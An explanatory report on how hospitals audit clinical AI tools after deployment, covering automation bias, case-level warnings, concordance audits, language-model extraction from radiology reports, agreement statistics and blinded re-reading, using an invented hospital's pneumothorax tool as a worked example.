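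AI-drafted replies to patients often fail in more obvious ways. In one New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Mint reports that Mount Sinai paused a similar tool after doctors complained that they had to rewrite too much. One draft told a patient who had asked for a walker or cane that the system couldn't help. Staff readily notice a reply like that, so their low use of poor drafts is weak evidence of whether they would notice one wrong dose in a good draft.

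### Reading first and giving reasons

The most obvious remedy is to have clinicians form an opinion before they see the AI's. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (Pesapane) describes this as the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026) recommends it for pathology, along with marks that the pathologist can switch on and off.

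The trial by Everett and colleagues directly compared showing 70 US physicians the AI's opinion before or after they gave their own. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% overall and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI alone scored about 90%, and the researchers planted no errors. Physicians gain by deferring to an AI that accurate. The trial therefore gives some idea of how much accuracy physicians lose by giving their opinion first when the AI is right, but it doesn't show how much doing so protects against error when the AI is wrong.

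It also showed that the second opinion wasn't independent, because the language model had access to the physician's answers before giving its own. In a sample of cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A hospital that wants independent opinions from a language model and a doctor has to collect each without revealing the other. An image tool that receives only the scan doesn't have this problem.

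Another remedy is to require clinicians to give a reason for accepting an output. Many systems ask for a reason only when the clinician disagrees, which makes agreeing quicker. At the invented hospital, ten seconds of explanation for each of the 67 flags would take only about 11 minutes a month, though it would not help with the two misses.

Asking clinicians for their reasons can at least show how they use the tool. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their readings after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable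 for their decisions can reduce automation bias. A compulsory text box may not have that effect, because a tired radiologist can type "agree" for every case.

Explanations from the software seem to help little. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

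### Warnings about individual cases

A warning that singles out doubtful outputs lets clinicians focus on checking those. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because it saw both the benchmark accuracy and the case-specific ratings, the trial can't show which one helped.

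*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable monitor, built at Stanford, for software that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The researchers ran five separately trained models on the same scans as a commercial tool and counted how many agreed with it. If the tool reported a bleed and no more than two of the five agreed, the radiologist would get a warning. If the tool reported no bleed, the radiologist would get a warning only if all five disagreed.

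With bleeding in 5% of scans, warnings about reported bleeds improved the accuracy of the tool's positive results by 38% in relative terms. Only between one and two warnings per 1,000 scans were needless.

Warnings about missed bleeds prompt more needless checks for each error they uncover. The published results imply that if 50 of 1,000 scans showed a bleed, the tool would miss about 20 of the 50, and warnings would lead radiologists to about four of those misses and about 14 scans that the tool had read correctly. If 300 of the scans showed a bleed, the warnings would uncover more than 20 misses and prompt about 11 needless checks.

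*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), concludes that false warnings often outweigh the gains where bleeding is rare. That depends on how one weighs needless second looks against missed bleeds. Fourteen needless looks seem worthwhile to catch four brain bleeds that would otherwise be missed, if each look takes a few minutes. The more serious objection is that radiologists may stop heeding a warning that is wrong most of the time. The calculation assumes that they correct every error they are warned about, and the planted-error experiments give little reason to expect that. If they corrected half, the same 14 needless looks would catch only two bleeds.

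The monitor can also give radiologists false confidence in a wrong result. The commercial tool was wrong on 592 of the 2,919 test scans, and all five models agreed with it on 138 of those. That is 23% of the tool's errors, a more relevant figure for a safeguard than the 4% of all scans that Fang and colleagues report. Most of the 138 scans showed either extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. Radiologists also find such scans hard, so the monitor is most likely to give false confidence on the scans where they most need a warning.

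## How is a concordance audit carried out?

A concordance audit reviews weeks or months of scans together to show how often the AI and the clinicians agree, and why they disagree when they do. This differs from a warning about a single scan, which reaches the radiologist while she can still act on it. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for departments in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), includes a sample protocol for a tool that looks for pneumothorax on chest radiographs, as the invented hospital's tool does.

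The guidance distinguishes auditing from evaluation and monitoring. Evaluation confirms, before or at deployment, that a tool performs as expected. An audit is a structured, periodic review of the tool's outputs against a reference standard. Monitoring is routine or continuous tracking of operating figures, such as how long results take or what share of scans the tool flags.

Monitoring is quick and can reveal faults that a concordance audit would miss. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 AI tools that the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, built for its own radiologists. Weekly counts of how often each tool had run showed that two had stopped running, so a concordance audit would have had no outputs from them to compare. In one case, a type of MRI scan had started to arrive under a new description, which the routing software didn't recognise.

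But run counts and flag rates can't show whether the outputs are right. The invented hospital's flag count would hardly change if the tool missed twice as many collapsed lungs. Someone has to compare the tool's results with the reports to notice the extra misses.

### Shadow mode, then live use

The sample protocol has two phases. In shadow mode, the tool runs on real radiographs but its results are hidden from the radiologists, so the auditors can compare them with independently written reports. In the live phase, the radiologists can see the results, and the auditors repeat the comparison periodically to check for drift in the tool's or the radiologists' performance. Agreement is less informative in this phase because a radiologist who has seen a flag may simply have followed it.

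During shadow mode, the tool may flag a collapsed lung that the radiologist misses. If the auditors don't find the case until they meet at the end of the month, the patient may have gone home weeks earlier. The hospital should decide before the phase begins how soon someone will check such cases and who will call the patient.

Auditors also need to know which version of the software they are auditing. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the inventory must include the current version and the year it was installed. The year alone is too coarse for an audit, because if the vendor updates the tool on 15 March, the figures for March mix two versions, and better results from one can hide worse results from the other.

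### The simple audit and the full audit

For the simple audit, reviewers collect every radiograph the tool flagged over a set period, check each image and report, and calculate the positive predictive value. At the invented hospital, they would review 67 radiographs a month and find 18 correct flags, or 27%. For each correct flag, they also check whether the emergency doctors recorded the pneumothorax before the radiologist's report arrived. If the doctors had recognised 9 of 18 cases during shadow mode and 14 of 18 once they could see the flags, the tool would seem to be helping patients get treatment sooner.

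The simple audit leaves out the 933 unflagged radiographs, so it can't measure sensitivity. If the number of correct flags fell from 18 to 16, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the tool had got worse or fewer patients had collapsed lungs.

For the full audit, staff search all the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, exclude phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and match each report to the tool's output. If the radiologist's report counts as correct for now, a month at the invented hospital looks like this:

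| | Report describes a pneumothorax | Report describes none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the radiograph | 18 true positives | 49 false positives | 67 |
| Tool does not flag it | 2 false negatives | 931 true negatives | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Concordance is the share of cases in the two cells where the tool and the report agree:

concordance = (true positives + true negatives) ÷ all cases = (18 + 931) ÷ 1,000 = 94.9%

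The full audit finds the tool's two misses. It also reduces the number of images experts have to review, from all 67 flags to the 51 disagreements. But nobody rechecks the 18 radiographs on which the tool and the radiologist both saw a pneumothorax, and they could both be wrong.

### Settling the disagreements

Adjudication is expert review that settles which conclusion was right. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that expert radiologists do it but leaves the details to the hospital. It seems sensible for reviewers not to adjudicate their own reports, and to see both conclusions without knowing which came from the software. At three minutes a case, reviewing 51 disagreements a month would take about two and a half hours.

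Suppose the radiologists had overlooked one of the 18 pneumothoraces that the tool flagged. Their reports would then describe only 19 pneumothoraces, the tool would appear to have raised 50 false flags, and concordance would be 94.8%. When the adjudicators confirm that the lung had collapsed, the audit team has to move that case from the false positives to the true positives. The sample protocol defines a false positive as a flag that the report doesn't confirm, so a team that took it literally could easily skip this step and count the tool's most valuable result of the month as an error.

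The protocol has a separate measure for such cases, the enhanced detection rate, which auditors calculate in shadow mode:

enhanced detection rate = confirmed cases that the tool flagged and the report missed ÷ all confirmed cases

Here the rate is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. This is the most that the tool's flags could add to the radiologists' detection, because it assumes that a radiologist who saw the flag would have acted on it. She might not have done so after a few weeks in which nearly three in four flags were false. The rate also doesn't account for the burden of the 49 false flags. Because it is based on a single patient, one more or one fewer would have made it 10% or zero, so a hospital of this size would need to calculate it over a much longer period.

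### Accept, edit, add or reject

If the hospital logs sign-off, auditors can also sort what clinicians did with each output into four categories and count each one. For the numbers below, we assume that three of the 18 correct flags had the box in the wrong place.

| Outcome | What the clinician does | Cases in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Keeps the output as it is | 946 (15 flags and 931 blank results) |
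| Edit | Keeps the finding but corrects a detail, such as its position or size | 3 |
| Add | Records a finding that the tool missed | 2 |
| Reject | Removes a finding that the tool reported | 49 |

The two-by-two table has no category for edits, so a case in which the tool detects a collapsed lung but misplaces the box counts as a true positive. Concordance is 94.9% by this method and 94.6% if the hospital counts edits as disagreements. The difference is small for a tool that answers yes or no, but it could be very large for one that measures organs or drafts text, because most corrections to those outputs are edits.

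Mayo's radiologists use a similar scheme for four of their tools. They can accept a result, reject it or send it to imaging specialists for rework. There is no "add" button, probably because these tools mainly outline and measure parts of the body rather than search for unexpected disease. According to Cook and colleagues, a rejection typically means that the scan was too noisy to measure, so a scanner could cause a rise in rejections as easily as the software could. Radiologists can also use a result without pressing any button. The number of responses to one tool once jumped because a new user had been responding to the wrong tool's results.

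Missing responses can distort the figures badly. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025), one radiologist said that people tend to click on the errors and skip the normal cases. If the invented hospital's radiologists recorded all 51 disagreements but only a tenth of the 949 agreements, the logged concordance would be about 65%.

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, on software that grades prostate biopsies, recommends logging the AI's output, the final diagnosis, whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the output, and why the pathologist accepted or rejected it. Auditors could then tell whether the pathologist agreed with the software from the start or changed the diagnosis to match its output. If only final decisions are logged, both cases count as agreement.

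### Language models that read the reports

Reading 1,000 reports at a minute each takes nearly 17 hours, so a full manual audit is hard to sustain. A keyword search is faster but handles sentences such as "the pneumothorax has resolved" poorly. Language models process such phrasing more accurately, and the largest audit schemes now depend on them.

The American College of Radiology launched one such scheme, a registry called Assess-AI, in November 2024. Participating hospitals send in the imaging AI's results, the text of the radiologists' reports with identifying details removed, patient demographics and technical details of the scans. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model answers "positive" or "negative" to a question about each report, such as whether the radiologist reports bleeding inside the skull. The registry then compares the answer with the imaging AI's result.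 The college calls these answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them, and it acknowledges that language models can hallucinate and be overconfident. Fees range from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 for those new to the college's registries.

According to the American College of Radiology, its Assess-AI registry now covers 12 uses of imaging AI, including pneumothorax, blood clots in the lungs and fractures of the neck. Hospitals investigate their own discordant cases with software that the college supplies. This makes sense because the reports in the registry no longer identify the patients. Some of the 12 uses don't have a yes-or-no answer. A tool that estimates a child's bone age, for example, gives a number, so somebody has to decide how many months apart two estimates can be and still count as agreeing.

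The registry also lets a hospital compare its concordance with the national figure and with similar hospitals. If concordance falls at one hospital and holds steady elsewhere, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner. If it falls everywhere after the same update, the software is the more likely cause. A hospital auditing alone would have trouble telling these causes apart.

#### What extraction errors do to the count

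Suppose the language model misreads 1% of the invented hospital's reports, at random and in both directions. The tool and the radiologists perform exactly as before, but the audit's results change:

| | Every report read correctly | 1% of reports misread |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Apparent misses by the tool | 2 | 11 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 62% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 27% | 27% |

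Concordance hardly changes, but sensitivity appears to fall sharply, because 931 radiographs have neither a flag nor a reported pneumothorax, and the language model misreads about nine of their reports as positive. Each of these nine is counted as a pneumothorax that the tool missed, so the false misses far outnumber the two real ones.

Random variation from month to month averages out over a large volume of reports, which is why one radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues thought automated extraction might be good enough at that scale. But the number of false misses grows in proportion to the number of reports. Having someone read the 11 reports behind the apparent misses takes fairly little work and removes nearly all of the false ones.

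Extraction errors matter less when the hospital only wants to know whether something has changed. For that purpose, the Royal College of Radiologists considers full adjudication unnecessary as long as the auditors apply the same method each time. Switching to a new language model changes the method. If the new model misread 3% of reports where the old one misread 1%, measured concordance would drop from 94.0% to 92.2%, and auditors would wrongly blame the imaging tool. Running the new model on a few months of old reports would expose the problem.

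The evidence on how well language models extract diagnoses from reports is mixed. *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction* compares ChatGPT-4.0 with ten human readers at picking the main diagnosis from six options in reports of bone, joint and muscle scans. The model was right 95.7% of the time and the readers 86.5%. The test had only 23 cases, but it suggests that audits by hand contain extraction errors too.

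*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a much larger project with less encouraging results. To assess a triage tool, researchers used nine language models to look for bleeding inside the skull in the reports of 29,766 head CT scans. The best two models reached an area under the curve of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A hospital should therefore measure its own language model's error rate on a few hundred reports that a radiologist has read before it trusts the totals.

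Some errors come from the wording of the reports. A radiologist may write that she "cannot exclude" a small pneumothorax, and a prompt that allows only two answers forces the language model to choose one. If the department's radiologists became more cautious in their wording, concordance could change even if the tool and the patients stayed the same. One department in the study by Chow and colleagues avoided this problem by having radiologists enter a designated code for their conclusion when they reported a chest X-ray. This takes radiologists a little time on every report, but auditors no longer need a language model.

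### Auditing drafted text

A drafted clinic note has no single finding to agree or disagree with. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, propose breaking it into separate factual statements. A clinician or a documentation specialist takes a sample of finished notes and judges each statement against the evidence as supported, unsupported or indeterminate. The main measure is then:

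unsupported-statement rate = unsupported statements ÷ (supported + unsupported statements)

Suppose reviewers check 50 notes with 40 statements each and find 1,900 supported, 20 unsupported and 80 indeterminate. The unsupported rate, which excludes indeterminate statements, is 20 ÷ 1,920, or about 1%. Smith and Judeh want hospitals to report the indeterminate statements separately because, if all 80 were wrong, the true rate would be 5%. A hospital that deletes its recordings early will have more indeterminate statements, and so a less reliable rate, than one that keeps them until the audit ends.

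The rate gives every statement equal weight, so an invented drug allergy counts the same as an invented remark about the weather. Adding 40 correct but useless statements to each note could also halve the rate. Auditors could guard against both problems by also reporting the number of serious unsupported statements per note.

Omissions need to be measured separately. In an example from Smith and Judeh, a woman who takes oral contraceptives develops a blood clot in her lungs after a long flight, but the record contains only "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation". Both statements are true, so the unsupported-statement rate is zero, but the next doctor can't see what probably caused the clot. Smith and Judeh therefore suggest also tracking clinically relevant omissions and the share of drafts that need major correction. To find omissions, a reviewer has to go through the consultation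 and check whether the relevant details are in the note, which takes longer than checking the statements already there.

The audit's results also depend on which text the reviewers sample. A finished note has already been through sign-off, so its error rate reflects both the software and the clinician. To learn how often the software errs, the hospital has to audit the original drafts too. If the drafts had an unsupported-statement rate of 3% and the signed notes 1%, clinicians would be removing about two-thirds of the unsupported statements. Smith and Judeh propose the measure but give no results from a hospital that has tried it.

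### How many hospitals do this?

In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage of testing. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with past reports by hand, and only one radiologist described using software to read the reports. Chow and colleagues chose interviewees who had experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments were probably doing less.

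The main obstacle was time. One interviewee had done the work unpaid, and another pointed out that hospitals buy AI to reduce radiologists' workload, while extra clicking adds to it. Even a large, well-equipped organisation can be slow to start monitoring. Mayo put its first tool into full use in November 2019, but Cook and colleagues date serious monitoring efforts from the spring of 2024.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a more widely quoted figure, that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The number comes from a review of 692 devices, which counted those whose approval documents contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Such a study is narrower than a plan, and the figure doesn't measure how many hospitals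 run their own audits. It does suggest that hospitals can't count on the vendor to have a surveillance plan ready.

More recent descriptions show little sign of major change. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the monitoring of radiology AI as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that some NHS trusts still lack the software for large automated audits. The College considers targeted manual review an adequate substitute on a smaller scale.

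In the United States, pressure to audit is coming from the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. In June 2026 the Joint Commission (2026) introduced a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems that covers monitoring but doesn't certify individual AI products. At the same time, the coalition released more detailed playbooks, which the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) describes as a practical framework for organisations seeking the certification. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* reports that an 18-hospital system in New Jersey became the first to earn the certification, in late July.

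The monitoring section of the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* tells hospitals to test their tools regularly, compare outputs with known values, assess relevant outcomes, build a dashboard and set up a way to report continuing errors to leaders and vendors. It doesn't specify a minimum level of agreement, a sample size or an interval between checks. A concordance audit would satisfy much of this list, but a less strict programme might too. By contrast, a joint statement from several international radiology societies, cited by Chow and colleagues, recommends re-evaluating every model at least once a year, and preferably monitoring it continuously.

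The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI base how often a tool should be checked on how close it is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performed badly. They want more frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions and only periodic ones on tools that help with administration or documentation. This distinction works well for scheduling software but less well for AI-drafted notes, because a wrong dose in a signed note can reach the patient through the next doctor who relies on it.

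## What does agreement with clinicians show about accuracy?

Like overall accuracy, concordance alone is a poor basis for choosing software, because it can favor a program that never flags anything. At the invented hospital, such a program would agree with the radiologists on 98% of radiographs, against 94.9% for the working tool.

Rare conditions have the same effect in real hospitals. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool that looks for incidental pulmonary emboli, which are blood clots in the lungs that show up on CT scans ordered for another reason. Radiologists at a US health system with 17 sites reported such clots on 457 of 37,191 scans. The tool missed 121 of the 457, or 26.5%. It still agreed with the radiologists' reports on about 99.5% of all scans, but a tool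 that never flagged anything would have agreed on 98.8%.

The same study gives a higher miss rate, 31.1%, for the cases with the best evidence. In 61 patients, a dedicated scan within 30 days confirmed a clot that the first report had described or listed as possible. The tool had missed the clot in 19 of these patients.

### Agreement beyond chance

Statisticians often correct for this problem with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level that chance would produce:

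kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the tool and the reports would match if the tool placed the same number of flags at random. The invented hospital's tool flags 6.7% of radiographs, and the reports describe a pneumothorax on 2%. By chance, both would be positive on 0.067 × 0.020 of the radiographs and both negative on 0.933 × 0.980, for a total of 0.9157. Kappa is therefore (0.949 − 0.9157) ÷ (1 − 0.9157), or about 0.40. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance, which is the score of the program that never flags anything.

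Kappa identifies the useless program, but it also depends on how common the condition is. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives an example in which two raters agree on most cases but kappa is below zero. If the hospital's tool kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would be 0.74 among breathless patients of whom one in ten had a pneumothorax. With the same sensitivity and specificity, kappa would drop to 0.25 if pneumothorax became half as common as it is now. An auditor who watched only kappa could mistake a change in the patients for a change in the tool.

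*High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that an alternative measure, AC1, is more stable when one outcome dominates. But AC1 brings back the original problem, because it is higher for the program that does nothing than for the working tool.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) discourages relying on any single measure of overall agreement, including kappa. It recommends reporting the full two-by-two table and two rates. Positive percent agreement is the share of positive reports that the tool flagged, and negative percent agreement is the share of negative reports that it left unflagged.

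| | Working tool | Program that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Positive percent agreement | 90% | 0% |
| Negative percent agreement | 95% | 100% |

The last two rows are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity. FDA guidance reserves those terms for comparisons with a reference standard, and a routine radiology report usually doesn't qualify as one. The guidance is for manufacturers, but the same statistics apply when a hospital audits its own tool.

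### What counts as agreement

*Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared a tool's results with radiologists' reports on 3,113 people at three Korean health-screening centres. Concordance was 86.8%. A tool that never flagged anything would have scored 89.0%, because 2,770 of the reports described nothing abnormal.

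The Korean tool did not flag 59 (17%) of the 343 abnormal cases. Some of those 59 probably aren't errors, because the manufacturer built the tool to find nodules or masses, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and pneumothorax, while Kim and colleagues also counted old scars and calcified spots as abnormal. But the tool and the report also disagreed on 23 of the 90 cases with a significant abnormality.

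The Korean study used the categories accept, edit, add and reject, and treated only "reject" as disagreement. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, applied much the same rule to a Thai chest X-ray tool and reported 93.6% concordance on 19,871 radiographs. In their scheme, "add" means the tool flagged at least one finding and the radiologist added others. A radiograph on which the tool marked an enlarged heart but missed fluid around the lung would therefore count as agreement.

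Chamveha and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the radiologist is adding to the tool's findings without contradicting them. That is reasonable for a study of agreement between radiologists and software, but when measuring accuracy, an added finding counts as a miss by the tool. Readers can use the published counts to recalculate the results under stricter rules, both for what the tool found and for where it placed the findings.

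| Categories counted as agreement | Findings (19,871 radiographs) | Locations (4,549 radiographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, edit and add | 93.6% | 94.7% |
| Agree and edit | 89.3% | 78.2% |
| Agree only | 79.2% | 17.3% |

The measure of agreement on findings was also fairly lenient. The researchers merged five findings, including masses, nodules and fluid in the lungs, into one group, so a tool that mistook a mass for fluid would still count as agreeing completely.

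In other respects the Thai figure is more informative than the Korean one. Specialist radiologists had verified the labels, and a tool that never flagged anything would have scored only about 57%, because so many of the radiographs were abnormal. However, the radiographs came from the hospital that supplied the training data. Average sensitivity was 92% at that hospital and 82% on radiographs from 13 other Thai hospitals.

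A strict definition of agreement can make a tool look very poor. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, counted a scan as fully concordant only if the tool and the report matched on the presence, number, size and location of the nodules. Just 104 of 650 scans (16%) met this standard. The figure would have been 48% if differences over nodules too minor to affect care had counted as agreement. The line between minor and important nodules is a little uncertain, because the study generally defines important nodules as 6 mm or larger, but its illustrations of missed important nodules include one of 4 mm and one of 2 mm.

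A hospital comparing two products should therefore ask for the number of cases in each category and apply one rule to both.

Leaving out difficult cases also raises agreement. In a study of a second tool, which looks for clots on scans ordered to find them, Mansuri and colleagues excluded 9,812 of 40,490 scans because the report was inconclusive or described the images as inadequate. This was reasonable because such reports give no clear answer to compare with the tool's, but a radiologist might most want a second opinion on those scans. In the remaining scans, the tool found 99.3% of the largest clots, which straddle the main artery to both lungs, and 72.9% of those in the smallest branches.

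### When clinicians have seen the output

Once a tool is in use, its output can influence the reports that auditors later compare it with. Suppose the invented hospital's radiologists become less careful, accepting 20 of the 49 false flags and overlooking both pneumothoraces that the tool missed.

| | Radiologists correct every error | Radiologists become less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 94.9% | 97.1% |
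| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Positive percent agreement | 90% | 100% |
| Share of flags that the reports confirm | 27% | 57% |
| Patients with a wrong report | 0 | 22 |

Every measure of agreement improves, even though the tool is no better and 22 patients have a wrong report. The FDA warns that a comparison that includes the tested product's own results tends to favour the product.

Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their study. They think it arises mainly when a flag prompts a radiologist to report a subtle clot she would otherwise have overlooked. They consider it implausible that a missing flag would dissuade her from reporting a clot she had seen. They may be right, but a missing flag could also lead her to search less thoroughly and never see the clot. This is a concern because the mammography readers found fewer cancers when the software missed them. If the same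 happened with clots, the tool's true miss rate would be higher than 26.5%.

Clinicians who see a tool's output don't always agree with it. The radiologists in the lung nodule study had full access to the tool's results, but concordance was low, and Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues infer from this that many radiologists didn't rely on the tool.

### Learning or deference?

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied eight sites of a US health system that introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism between 2019 and 2022. They used data from 117,063 scans, more than half taken after the tool was introduced. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. When the tool flagged nothing, they reported a clot in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

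The radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly, and either would raise concordance.

Some rejections were probably mistakes that the radiologists could have learned from. In 31% of patients scanned again within 30 days of a rejected flag, both the tool and the radiologist recognised a clot on the later scan. But the percentages imply only about 26 such patients, and a new clot can form in a month.

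How radiologists used the tool is some evidence that they weren't simply deferring to it. Those who hovered the cursor over the tool's key image least often, for 8% of flags, accepted 81% of all flags, while those who hovered for about a quarter accepted 91%. If radiologists were accepting flags without looking, one would expect those who hovered least to accept the most. The typical radiologist hovered for only 32% of flags, but this need not mean careless acceptance, because radiologists can check a flag on the scan itself, which they had nearly always opened before the alert arrived.

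The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero, but a rate of zero could be chance when there are so few flags. That radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month, so would see about seven flags a year. Someone who rejects 12% of flags on average has about a 41% chance of rejecting none out of seven.

Learning and deference would both lead radiologists to accept more flags. With about 11 flags per 100 scans, the fall in rejections should have added about two positive reports per 100 scans. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in the diagnosis rate, which averaged about 10% both before and after the tool was introduced. Monthly swings between 7% and 14% may have hidden an increase. The tool may also have begun to raise fewer false flags, which would have lowered the rejection rate even if the radiologists' behavior hadn't changed. The vendor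 improved the interface during the study, though the researchers describe the core functions as consistent.

The limited evidence slightly favours learning. In a better test, experts would re-read flags that radiologists accepted in the first and second years, without knowing which year each flag came from. A higher share of false flags among those accepted in the second year would suggest deference.

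### Errors that both sides make

An audit that reviews only disagreements never examines a case that the tool and the radiologist both got wrong. Wiklund, Medson and Elf (2022), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer*, show how much this can matter. They re-read all 1,892 chest CT scans that a Swedish hospital had performed on cancer patients over a year, and then ran a commercial tool on them. The re-reading found incidental clots on 75 scans, of which the original reports had mentioned only 16. The tool's apparent performance depends on what one compares it with:

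| | Original reports | Reports corrected after review of disagreements | Every scan re-read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans counted as showing a clot | 16 | 68 | 75 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 23% | 96% | 96% |

Of the 55 flags that look false when checked against the original reports, 52 were real clots that the radiologists had not reported. Those 55 made up more than three-quarters of the tool's flags. Reviewing the cases where the tool and the reports disagree corrects this error, but the tool's sensitivity still appears to be 100%, because the radiologists had not reported any of the seven clots it missed.

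FDA calls reviewing only the disagreements "discrepant resolution." The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from those cases alone, even when the review uses a reference standard. The review can, however, show whether the tool or the radiologists were right more often.

The answer varies widely between studies. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* reports an audit at one NHS trust in which reviewers confirmed only 11.5% of the suspected clots that software had flagged and radiologists had not reported. In the lung nodule study, the expert sided with the radiologist in all but two of 546 disagreements with the tool, though he could see both the tool's output and the original report when he decided.

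Shared errors can also be common. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed mammograms that either AI or another radiologist had already marked. Pathology and two years of follow-up established which cases were cancer. The first and second readers reached the same conclusion in 1,479 of 1,760 readings, and both were wrong in 233 of those (16%). The second reader missed a cancer 45 times, and in 32 of those cases the first reader had missed it too. The 16% doesn't carry over to ordinary screening, where cancers are far rarer, but it shows that agreement can be a weak guarantee of accuracy.

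### Blinded re-reading

The most direct remedy is a second reading by a radiologist who sees neither the tool's output nor the original report. The quickest place to start is with radiographs on which the tool and the report both found a pneumothorax. With the less careful radiologists described above, the invented hospital would have 38 of these a month. Re-reading them at three minutes each would take just under two hours and could expose all 20 false findings. The hospital should mix in other radiographs so that the reader doesn't know every one was reported as a pneumothorax.

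Blinding can fail at a later stage. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, radiologists at three centres read every scan without seeing the AI's results. But the senior panel that set the reference standard also discussed cases where the AI and the radiologists disagreed, so the AI's output influenced which diagnoses the panel reconsidered. The researchers left out cases the panel couldn't settle.

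While a tool runs in shadow mode, as in an NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the hospital doesn't need a separate blinded reading.

A second radiologist can overlook what the first one overlooked. Mansuri and colleagues argue that one extra reader could not settle subtle cases on which radiologists often disagree, and that these would need a panel. In the Swedish study, one radiologist did the full re-reading and a second looked only at the scans with clots, so even the figure of 75 may be too low.

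### Sampling the agreed negatives

Re-reading the 931 radiographs on which the tool and the reports both found nothing would take about 47 hours a month. The FDA accepts a less time-consuming design, in which experts check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. The usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity don't work on such a sample, because it includes all of the disagreements but only some of the agreements.

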